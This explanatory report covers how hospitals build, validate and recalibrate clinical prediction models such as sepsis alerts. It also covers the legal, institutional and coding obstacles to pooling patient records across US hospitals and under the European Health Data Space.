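# Why health systems train clinical prediction models on local data, and what national validation and certification standards would need to provide

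## How a clinical prediction model is built, moved to another hospital and tested

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned program that estimates the probability of an outcome from a patient's recorded data. Hospitals use these models to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, may deteriorate on the ward, or may return soon after discharge. The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital records care, and the prediction usually appears there as a score or an alert.

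Researchers build far more models than hospitals use. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19 alone. The models that hospitals do use often have little evidence behind them. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed published accounts of 56 models in clinical use and found that only 27% had been tested on outside patients, while 13% had been updated since going live. Testing on outside patients matters because patients and recording habits differ between hospitals.

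### From the record to an alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and is often fatal. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, set up the second version of a sepsis warning model from Epic, a maker of EHR software. Epic fixed the type of model and its inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications. Hospital staff then had to find the local equivalent of each input, because a hospital files its measurements under its own names and codes. They also had to decide how to interpret missing entries. For example, if the record had no entry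 for oxygen delivery, the team assumed that the patient was breathing room air.

A model learns from past patients whose outcome is known. Patient records rarely state when sepsis began, so developers use a rule to compute the outcome label. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give a working version of Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. It requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Suspected infection means an order for a body fluid culture, with the first of at least two antibiotic doses falling between 72 hours before and 24 hours after that order. Organ dysfunction means a change of at least two points on a standard organ failure scale between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

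The definition of sepsis affects which patients count as cases. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The sepsis rate was 2.9% under Sepsis-3. It was 1.2% under the definition behind SEP-1, a federal measure of hospital quality, and 2.0% under the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance.

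Developers then turn the label into training targets. For example, *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper on intensive care patients, counts every hour from six hours before the computed onset as positive. All earlier hours are negative, as is every hour for patients who never develop sepsis. A model trained on these targets estimates the chance of sepsis within the next six hours.

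The simplest kind of model is a logistic regression:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of sepsis, logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and each x is an input such as heart rate. Fitting, or training, the model means finding the values of the parameters (the β's) that make the outcomes in the training data most probable. Epic's newer score instead uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For any type of model, the parameters depend on whose records it was trained on. They can also fit quirks of those records that will not recur, which is called overfitting. Mass General Brigham chose local training, which means fitting the parameters on the records of the health system that will use the model. It used about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023.

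Once running, the model gave every adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. A hospital has to choose the threshold score at which the software alerts staff, and the right threshold depends on the harm done by a missed case and by a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of surgery on ovarian tumours. A surgeon who performs the more extensive operation whenever the risk of cancer is 10% or more accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Mass General Brigham first ran the model in silent mode, in which the software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, and the team compared them with what happened to the patients.

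### What the performance measures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the model raised an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it did not. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. At a threshold of 9, the Mass General Brigham model had a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 81% and a PPV of 11%, so staff would have had to assess about nine patients with alerts to find one with the outcome.

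Clinicians feel the PPV most directly, and it depends on how common the outcome is:

PPV = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

Suppose two hospitals with 1,000 patients each install a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Sepsis develops in 7% of patients at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B.

| | Hospital A (7%) | Hospital B (2%) |
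|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 56 | 16 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
| PPV | 56/149 = 38% | 16/114 = 14% |

With the same model and threshold, staff at Hospital B face six false alarms for every true one, while staff at Hospital A face fewer than two. The hospitals' sepsis rates are realistic, since Wong and colleagues found rates from 2.2% to 7.1% across four US health systems.

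Specificity also varies between health systems. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each system so that the model would catch 60% of cases, which required a score of 14 at one system and 37 at another. Specificity then ranged from 83% to 96%. The University of Michigan had the lowest PPV, 13%, even though 5.9% of its patients had sepsis, and its specificity was the lowest of the four. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest sepsis rate, 2.2%, but a PPV of 20%. A hospital therefore has to measure its own PPV, because it cannot calculate it from its sepsis rate and a specificity published elsewhere.

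All three of these measures change with the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with a high AUROC can still produce poor alerts. Dutta and colleagues found a higher AUROC for the SEP-1 definition of sepsis than for Sepsis-3 (0.94 and 0.89) but a lower PPV (6.8% and 11.4%), because fewer patients meet the SEP-1 definition. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. The AUROC also varies with the mix of patients. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the Mass General Brigham model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients are very ill and harder to tell apart.

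Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it assigns a 10% risk will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For example, dividing every prediction by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Calibration also tends to worsen sooner than ranking when time passes or the place changes. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite the use of EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUROC showed no steady decline over that period.

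Because a sepsis model scores each patient many times, evaluators also have to decide what to count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's score at three hospitals around Boston in two ways. The per-patient method used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%. The hourly method used the recent scores at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-patient method makes the model look better because it uses hindsight to choose which score to judge and ignores false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later developed sepsis. The hourly method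 is nearer to what a nurse experiences, but its results depend heavily on the details. Wong and colleagues, using locally trained versions and another way of counting single predictions, got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon.

### Internal, external and local validation

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as its training data. In cross-validation, a common technique, developers split the data into, for example, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. This exposes overfitting but does not show how the model would perform at other hospitals.

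External validation tests a model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the model must run as its developers specified it, with no refitting. Transport means using a model at a site it was not trained on, and transport loss is the performance lost there. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a study of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of that drop arose because the outside patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike than ordinary patients are. Developers who hold data from several hospitals can estimate the loss in advance with internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out one hospital at a time, fits the model on the rest and tests it on the one left out.

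Local validation tests a model on the patients of the hospital that will use it, before use and again afterwards. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) describes running the model on historical records, then in silent mode on current patients, fine-tuning it on data from the silent period, and repeating the test as patients and practices change. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) also recommend a local study before use, arguing that even dozens of good external validations cannot guarantee that a model will perform well at the next hospital.

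A rule of thumb in that paper is that a local test needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A hospital with a sepsis rate of 7% needs about 1,400 admissions to reach 100 cases, and one with a rate of 2% needs 5,000. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, which are small rural facilities, had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months.

### The choices of a hospital offered an outside model

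When a vendor or another health system offers a hospital a sepsis model, the hospital can use it unchanged, move the threshold, recalibrate it, refit it, or decline it and build its own. These options are listed roughly from least to most work.

Using the model unchanged still takes work. Staff have to map the inputs and validate the model locally on past patients with computed outcome labels to learn how useful its alerts are. The hospitals in the study by Tuttle and colleagues were at this stage, using Epic's general version and the threshold of 25 that the vendor recommended for a first evaluation.

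Moving the threshold requires no statistical modelling. The hospital needs the same labelled patients and a group of clinicians to decide how many false alarms ward staff can handle. Hospital B in the example above could raise its threshold to get a better PPV, but it would miss more cases.

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks with two numbers:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

Recalibration converts the original prediction p into a corrected one, p′, using logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p). An analyst estimates a and b by logistic regression on local patients. Changing a moves all risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. Suppose a well-calibrated model moves from Hospital A to Hospital B, and the only difference is that the sepsis rate is 7% at A and 2% at B. Then b is 1 and a is logit(2%) − logit(7%), about −1.3. A patient whom the original model put at 20%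 now gets a risk of about 6%. The method needs only the model's outputs and the local outcomes, so it works even when the vendor keeps the model's internals secret. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUROC. If a hospital uses only the model's alerts, changing the alert threshold would have the same effect. Recalibration is useful where clinicians read the number as a risk.

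Refitting keeps the list of variables and the type of model but re-estimates every parameter on local data. In *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found general agreement that recalibration is often enough when two settings differ little. Refitting is appropriate when the inputs relate differently to the outcome in the new setting, and it needs a larger sample than recalibration.

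In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) updated a model of death within a year of lung transplantation every three months, each time using the latest patients (about 456, with 60 deaths). Re-estimating only the intercept, a, gave much better calibration and an AUROC of 0.605, practically the same as the 0.603 of the model left unchanged. Refitting all 15 parameters lowered the AUROC to 0.570. Refitting on two years of new patients each time gave 0.601, still no better than leaving the model unchanged. The experiment shows that refitting on a few dozen deaths can lower a model's AUROC. However, it tested a small model over time within one national registry, so it does not settle what refitting achieves between hospitals, where the differences may be greater.

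Mass General Brigham was in a far better position. Its 250,000 training visits would have included about 7,000 sepsis cases at the rate it later measured. It also had people to map the inputs, write the database queries that compute the outcome, check those queries against individual patient records and run the silent evaluation. Its vendor's product allowed local training.

A hospital that builds its own model needs all of this, plus specialists to choose the outcome, inputs and algorithm, software to run the model on live records, and someone to maintain it. In return, it can predict exactly what its clinicians act on. Binuya and colleagues report a consensus against building a new model where a reasonable one exists, because doing so discards the findings of earlier studies and small datasets produce overfitted models. Around 60 models already exist for breast cancer prognosis, most with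 the same inputs. After any change to a model, a hospital should test it on patients whose data were not used to make the change.

### Records from other hospitals

A hospital with too few cases might look to its neighbours' records. American hospitals already send each other records for the care of individual patients through health information exchanges (HIEs), networks that link separate care organisations. *The 3 Key Forms of Health Information Exchange*, from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, describes clinicians sending referrals or laboratory results to colleagues, clinicians looking up the history of patients who arrive unplanned, and patients gathering their own records. The national layer is TEFCA, a network of networks that fulfils a mandate in a 2016 law, according to ASTP/ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access*. In June 2026 HHS, the US health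 department, announced that the number of records exchanged through TEFCA had grown from 10 million to more than 1 billion in under a year. ONC's *About Health Information Exchange* lists the permitted purposes as treatment, payment, healthcare operations, public health, decisions on government benefits and patients' access to their own records. The list does not name research or model training. An exchange built for looking up one patient at a time also does not produce the table a modeller needs, which has many thousands of patients, the same columns for each and a computed outcome.

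Two disputes follow, the first about where models should be trained. Instead of training locally, several health systems can use pooled training, which fits one model on their combined records, or federated training, in which they exchange model parameters and keep their records. Local training suits the model to the patients and recording habits of the hospital that will use it, but training on several systems supplies cases that a single hospital may lack. The second dispute is about who should check the models. Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to repeatedly test every model it uses. Mass General Brigham can do this, but a small rural hospital that sees a sepsis case or two a week may need help from the vendor, a larger partner or a national certification body.

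## Legal and institutional barriers to pooling patient records

Suppose five US hospitals with different owners want to combine their records to train one sepsis model. No federal law forbids this. The main privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), lets hospitals share records for many purposes, each with its own conditions. It requires them to share only when patients ask for their own records or when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigates compliance. The five hospitals must therefore find a legal way to share, and each must agree to use it, while a hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records can decide alone.

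### Operations or research

The HIPAA Privacy Rule covers protected health information, which is health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to do so. A hospital may use this information without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations" (running and improving the organisation). Research normally requires the patient's written authorisation or one of a few substitutes. The rule has no category for training a model, so the hospitals' lawyers first have to decide which of these uses it falls under.

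Under HIPAA, whether developing a prediction model counts as health care operations or research depends on the main purpose of the work. Quality improvement counts as operations unless its main purpose is to obtain "generalizable knowledge", while a systematic investigation designed to contribute to such knowledge is research. A health system that fits a sepsis model to its own patients to treat them better can reasonably classify the work as operations. Hospitals under common ownership can also choose to count as one organisation under HIPAA, which makes it easier to combine records within a system such as Mass General Brigham. A model that five unrelated hospitals build hoping others will adopt it looks much more like research. If the five hospitals build it only for their own use, lawyers could argue either way.

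Even if the lawyers classify the project as health care operations, one hospital may give another identifiable records for the second hospital's quality improvement only if both have had a relationship with the patient. Most patients at one hospital have never visited the other four. The hospitals can sometimes avoid this limit by all hiring the same company to handle their records, because that company may combine the records for analyses that serve each hospital's operations. The legal case for this is weaker if the company also plans to sell the finished model elsewhere, because the work then serves the company too.

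HHS revised the Privacy Rule in November 2026. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) reports that the revised rule clarifies that operations include coordinating an individual patient's care, and expressly permits hospitals to send records to social services and community organisations for that purpose. Hospitals have until July 19, 2027 to comply. None of the changes Hellman describes concerns research or model training.

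### What the hospitals have to remove

The Privacy Rule does not restrict de-identified data, so hospitals could remove identifying details from patient records before combining them. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two permitted methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital must remove 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers and photographs, and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. It must also reduce dates to the year, including the dates of laboratory tests. The Sepsis-3 label depends on the number of hours between the culture order and the first antibiotic, which cannot be computed from years alone. Each hospital therefore usually computes the label itself and converts each time into hours since admission before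 sharing the file.

That conversion preserves the order and spacing of events but loses the season, the day of the week and the time of day. In a Safe Harbor file, the visits Mass General Brigham used to train its model would be dated only by year, so a modeller could not train on spring patients and test on autumn ones, or adjust for the influenza season.

A hospital may also keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postal code) only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and otherwise has to replace them with 000. A readmission model would therefore lose most of what an address can reveal about local poverty or the distance to a clinic. The pooled file needs a marker for each hospital so that researchers can test the model on a hospital left out of training. The marker can be a neutral code, but naming a small-town hospital would reveal roughly where its patients live.

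Free text is the hardest part of a patient record to de-identify. Names, telephone numbers and dates can appear anywhere in a nurse's note, and hospitals have to remove them just as they would from a column of a table. The HHS Office for Civil Rights warns that local abbreviations, which outsiders cannot interpret, lead reviewers to remove too much or too little. Software can find most of these identifiers, but a program that catches 99% of a million names leaves 10,000 in the file. The simplest option is to leave the notes out, but the model then loses any useful information they contain.

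Expert Determination is more flexible. Someone with suitable statistical experience analyses the data and certifies that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is very small. There is no numerical threshold for "very small", and no specific qualification is required of the expert. The expert considers how stable a fact is, whether outsiders could find it next to a name, and how much it distinguishes one person from others. The combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, but year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for only about 0.04%. A laboratory result may also be unique, but few outsiders have a list of laboratory results with names attached. An expert may therefore let the hospitals keep the clinical detail that a sepsis model needs while making the demographic facts less precise.

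Hospitals have to pay for the expert analysis, and some experts certify data only for a limited period, after which they must examine new releases again. Small hospitals, which have the most to gain from other hospitals' records, may also lose more of their own data, because the expert may delete or blur records that stand out in a small population.

HIPAA also lets a hospital share what it calls a limited data set for research, public health or operations without patients' authorisation. The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but can keep full dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes. The recipient has to sign a data use agreement that sets out who may use the data and for what, and commits the recipient to protecting the data, reporting misuse and not identifying or contacting patients. The data remain protected health information, so losing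 them still has legal consequences.

| Route | Dates | Places | Free-text notes | What the hospitals need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Year only | First three ZIP digits, or 000 | After removing all 18 types of identifier | A reliable removal procedure |
| Expert Determination | As the expert allows | As the expert allows | As the expert allows | A documented expert analysis |
| Limited data set | Full | Town, state and five-digit ZIP code | After removing direct identifiers | A data use agreement |
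| Identifiable records for research | Full | Full | Full | Patients' authorisation or a waiver |

For a sepsis model built on vital signs, laboratory results and medications, the limited data set is usually the most practical choice because it keeps the dates and does not require expert certification.

### Ethics review and specially protected records

If the project is research, the hospitals also have to consider the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects research participants. It applies to federally funded research, and many institutions follow it for other research. An institutional review board (an ethics committee) or its staff decides whether the project needs full review. The rule usually does not cover work on data that the researchers cannot link to individuals. Since 2018 it has also exempted some research on identifiable records whose use HIPAA already governs.

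A project that needs fully identifiable records must get authorisation from each patient or a waiver from a review board or privacy board. Asking every patient is rarely realistic when the records cover hundreds of thousands of visits, many by people who have since moved or died. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research needs both the waiver and the identifiable records to be practicable. Federally funded projects at several US sites generally have to use a single review board, but in other projects each hospital may insist on its own.

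A federal regulation known as Part 2 gives extra protection to the records of programmes that treat addiction and receive federal assistance. Under a 2024 revision, a patient can give one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. Researchers can receive the records without that consent if they have the necessary research approvals, but they may not pass identifiable records on to others, which limits how several teams can use a shared pool. Hospitals can avoid these restrictions by leaving these patients out, but that distorts the data.

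In 2013 the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, began removing claims related to substance use from the files it gave researchers. Frakt and Bagley (2015), in *Protection or Harm?*, estimated that this affected about 4.5% of inpatient Medicare claims and 8% of inpatient Medicaid claims. The agency later restored the data. People who inject drugs have a high risk of serious infection, so a sepsis model trained without their records would miss a group it ought to recognise.

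HIPAA sets minimum privacy protections for patient records, and states can add stricter ones. In Minnesota, a hospital must tell patients that it may release their records to outside researchers and give them a chance to object. New York has separate confidentiality rules for information about HIV. If five hospitals in five states pool their records, each must follow its own state's law, so the pooled data may be missing different patients or information from each hospital. A model trained on that data could learn these gaps as if they were differences between patients.

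### Why exchange networks do not supply training data

ONC's *TEFCA Updates* (2026) reported in February that TEFCA, the national exchange framework, connected more than 70,000 sites. But participants may use it only for a fixed list of purposes, and each request must include a code for one of them.

The Sequoia Project, the non-profit that coordinates TEFCA for the government, publishes the list of authorised exchange purposes in its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP): Exchange Purposes (XPs)* (2026). The list that took effect on August 3, 2026 has the same six purposes that ONC gives for health information exchange in general, so it still does not include research or model training.

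Participants do not have to answer most requests. Health care providers must respond to requests under the main treatment code and to patients who want their own records. Participants that have arranged to send disability evidence to the Social Security Administration must answer its requests. Responses to other operations requests are recommended but optional, and the responder can charge a fee. The Sequoia Project had planned to make responses compulsory from February 16, 2026, for operations requests involving care coordination, quality reporting, and reporting for a set of health plan quality measures. The Sequoia Project's *SOP* (2025), a draft revision, deleted that plan.

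Among TEFCA's codes, the one for quality assessment and improvement comes closest to covering model training. The Sequoia Project's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP): Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation* (2026) restricts operations queries to health plans, health care providers that HIPAA covers, and organisations acting for them. It also excludes studies whose primary purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge, the same limit as in HIPAA. For optional requests, participants may choose their partners and agree on the fees, the data and the patients. Five hospitals could therefore try to arrange an exchange for a quality improvement model. They would still need to meet HIPAA's condition that both hospitals in an exchange have had a relationship with the patient. They would also have to assemble a table from records that are designed to be fetched for individual patients and in which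 the same facts are coded differently at each site.

Some regional exchanges keep a central store of records, which makes research easier. The Indiana Network for Patient Care, which the Regenstrief Institute manages for research, has supported studies for many years under agreements its member institutions made for that purpose. TEFCA participants have not made equivalent agreements.

### What the information-blocking rules compel

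The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, which the law firm Covington describes as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless an exception applies. The ban covers health care providers, health information exchanges and developers of certified record software. A provider violates it only if it knows the practice is unreasonable. The ban puts pressure on a hospital that refuses to send a patient's history to another doctor.

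The ban on information blocking puts little pressure on hospitals to contribute to a training set. It protects access to the electronic record, and does not require a hospital to create a de-identified extract for a modeller. A hospital may also refuse if the requester has not met a legal condition, such as obtaining a waiver, or if the request is infeasible to fulfil. A hospital that turns down a pooling project is therefore unlikely to break the rules in most cases, although the definition of information blocking is not limited to records requested for treatment.

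In December 2025 ONC proposed changes to these rules. They would have stated explicitly that access and use include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems, and would have narrowed or removed some exceptions. ONC worried in its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that some organisations were citing one exception for agreements it had never covered. The final rule of October 2026 cut back the certification requirements for record software but left information blocking for later. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reported the delay, and the EHR Association (2026), which represents software vendors, welcomed it as time for further consideration. The existing exceptions therefore still apply in December 2026. Even the proposed changes would have dealt mainly with how people and software reach records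 and when a holder may refuse, and would not have created a duty to supply training data.

*Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports ONC's finding that fewer companies may be impeding the flow of records, though some could be doing so frequently. That finding concerns ordinary exchange, so it provides little evidence of hospitals' willingness to pool records for training.

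### What institutions decline to do

By law, a hospital may not share identifiable records with an unrelated hospital for the recipient's operations unless both have a relationship with the patient. It also may not sell identifiable records without patients' authorisation, or release them for research without authorisation, a waiver or another recognised basis. Sharing a limited data set avoids most of these obstacles. In 2020 the National Institutes of Health set up the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, in which more than 70 institutions contributed limited data sets to a secure central store. Johns Hopkins University provided a central ethics review. The pandemic gave the hospitals an unusually strong reason to cooperate, and the government paid for the store. Without such incentives, it is often in a hospital's interest to keep its records to itself.

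The cost of a breach is one barrier to pooling records. Each copy of the records is another target for attackers, and a central store is especially attractive. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, exposed data on about 190 million people. In 2018 the insurer Anthem paid HHS $16 million to settle a case over a breach that affected nearly 79 million. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 put the average cost of a health care breach at $7.42 million, the highest of any industry. Limited data sets carry this liability too. A hospital that pools its records takes on the risk that another organisation will lose them, in return for a model that may not work better than a local one.

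Records also have commercial value. A hospital cannot freely sell identifiable records, but it can sell or license de-identified ones. In 2018 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, gave a start-up called Paige exclusive commercial rights to its archive of about 25 million tissue slides in return for a stake in the company. A hospital that can make money from its data has little reason to give it to a shared pool for free. Hospitals may be more willing to contribute if they own the pool. Truveta, a company that combines de-identified records from its members, began in 2021 with 14 health systems as its owners.

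Sharing patient records can damage patients' trust in a hospital even when a lawsuit over the sharing fails. The University of Chicago gave Google records from 2009 to 2016 for research on predictive models. The records included dates of service and de-identified notes, and the contract barred Google from identifying patients. A former patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify people by combining the dates with its own data on their movements. The suit brought the university unwelcome publicity. A federal appeals court dismissed it in 2023 because Dinerstein had not shown that Google had tried to identify him or that he had suffered concrete harm.

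Public reactions suggest that people's willingness to share health records depends heavily on who receives them. In a 2018 survey of 4,000 US adults by the investment firm Rock Health, 72% were willing to share their health data with their doctor and 11% with a technology company. In 2021, the National Health Service in England planned to collect records from family doctors into a central database for planning and research. More than a million people opted out in a single month, and the government postponed the plan. Opt-outs can also make the data less representative, because people who opt out may differ from those who stay.

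Pooling patient records incurs legal costs before any modelling begins. If every hospital sends records to every other, five hospitals need 10 two-way agreements and 20 hospitals need 190. A central store reduces this to one agreement per hospital, but lawyers must still settle who may use the data, who owns the model, who pays after a breach and what happens to the model if a hospital withdraws its records. Each hospital's privacy, security and research offices may want changes, and one slow office can delay everyone. Federated training avoids copying the records, but the hospitals still need to agree on most of these points. A hospital that trains a vendor's model locally can often rely on its existing contract.

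### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space entered into force on March 26, 2025. It requires hospitals and other organisations that hold health data to make the data available for approved secondary uses, which are uses beyond the patient's own care. The permitted purposes it lists include scientific research and the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems. It bans some other uses, such as advertising and insurance decisions that harm individuals.

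A modeller will apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state has to set up. The body will normally have three months to decide, and can extend this by three more. If it grants a permit, it will request the data from the hospitals, which will normally have up to three months to supply them. The modeller will receive anonymised data, or data with names replaced by codes if the project cannot work without linking records to individuals. The modeller will have to work in a secure computing environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. A trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so the authorities will have to decide how to check models before modellers take them out. Patients will have a right to opt out, although countries can allow exceptions for some important public purposes.

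Under this system, five hospitals would not need to negotiate with one another or agree to take part. A researcher could request records from all five, and the access body would decide whether to refuse. The hospitals would still record the same facts in different ways, and England's experience suggests that many patients might opt out.

Access to records under the European Health Data Space regulation has not started. The regulation's general provisions apply from March 26, 2027, by which time the European Commission is due to have settled many of the technical rules. The duty to supply most kinds of data for secondary use, including electronic health records, begins on March 26, 2029, and genetic and clinical trial data follow on March 26, 2031. Some countries already have national versions, such as Finland, where the permit authority, Findata, has handled applications since 2020. The United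 Kingdom is outside the scheme, and in England the health service is building its own secure environments where approved researchers can analyse records.

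## Why the same fact is recorded differently at different hospitals

Suppose the five hospitals have settled the legal questions and each has sent a limited data set to a central store. The modeller wants to combine the data into one table, with a row for each hour of each patient's stay and a column for each input. The files cannot be merged directly because each hospital chose its names, codes and routines to suit its own care and billing.

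Even within one hospital, wards may record the same fact differently. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 40 difficulties in preparing one hospital's records for prediction models. For example, one ward may record a "CVC" and another a "central venous catheter", while the kidney ward keeps its dialysis catheters in separate software. Staff who know the wards can reconcile such entries, but a modeller with files from five hospitals usually doesn't know any of the wards.

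### Names and units for tests and drugs

The standard remedy for laboratory tests is LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), a catalogue that gives each kind of test its own code. Each code specifies six attributes, including the substance measured, the type of sample and the way of expressing the result. Blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre therefore has a different code from blood glucose in millimoles per litre. A normal result is about 100 mg/dL, or 5.6 mmol/L. If a model trained on mg/dL received an unconverted 5.6, it would process a normal result as dangerously low blood sugar.

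LOINC helps only if laboratories choose the same code for the same test. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the codes that laboratory instrument manufacturers recommend with those in use at five large US medical centres. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%). Excluding covid-19 tests, one centre differed from the manufacturers on 106 of 197 tests and another on none of 29. The researchers had looked for centres with staff who knew their laboratory systems well, so mismatches may be more common at other hospitals.

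Units cause errors even after a test has a code. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, examined 6.3 billion results from US cancer patients, held by their employer, the data company ConcertAI. Only 73% had the unit listed for the test in the company's reference table, and 7% had no unit at all. Their program corrects records using hand-made tables of plausible values. For example, if a record gives a blood glucose of 100 g/dL, converting it would produce 100,000 mg/dL, which is outside the plausible range of 40 to 400, so the program assumes that someone dropped the "m" and changes only the unit. After correction, 99.7% of records had the expected unit, but that figure measures agreement with the company's own table, and a result can fall in the plausible range and still be wrong.

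Differences in coding can also make tests appear to be missing. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, which describes a project at German university hospitals, reports that even creatinine, a routine kidney test, has many possible LOINC codes, and that the hospitals did not supply all of them. If researchers searched for a code that a hospital did not use, its patients appeared never to have had the test.

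The US catalogue of drugs is RxNorm, which links brand names and products to their ingredients. The modeller must also decide what counts as receiving a drug, because a hospital may store orders, prescriptions and administrations in separate tables, and a patient may never have received a drug that a doctor ordered.

### Diagnosis codes written for billing

Hospitals record diagnoses using codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which US hospitals also use to bill insurers. Coders usually assign these codes after the patient has gone home, and the codes can overstate or understate what was wrong. Albu and colleagues write that the codes for an emergency visit may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in, while those for an inpatient stay also include chronic illnesses. A person with diabetes can therefore appear diabetic in one hospital's records but not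 in another's.

Codes assigned after discharge also reflect what happened during the stay. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital to train models that predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, with an AUROC of about 0.97. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which a doctor could not have had when a prediction would be useful. A code for a minor eye injury was also an important predictor in one model, possibly because staff document small complaints mainly when a patient is stable.

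Using an admission's diagnosis codes to predict an outcome within that same admission is a common mistake. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that had built models on one hospital's public databases. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation warns against it. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, but a hospital has them only for patients it has treated before.

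### Which moment a timestamp records

A laboratory result can have several recorded times: when a clinician ordered the test, when a nurse collected the sample, and when the preliminary and final results appeared. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 6:00 and the result appears at 8:00. Hospital A exports the collection time and Hospital B exports the result time. In the pooled table, a prediction made at 7:00 can use the result at Hospital A, an hour before it appeared. Testing would therefore overstate how well the model could perform in use at Hospital A. For blood cultures, a positive result often appears more than a day after collection.

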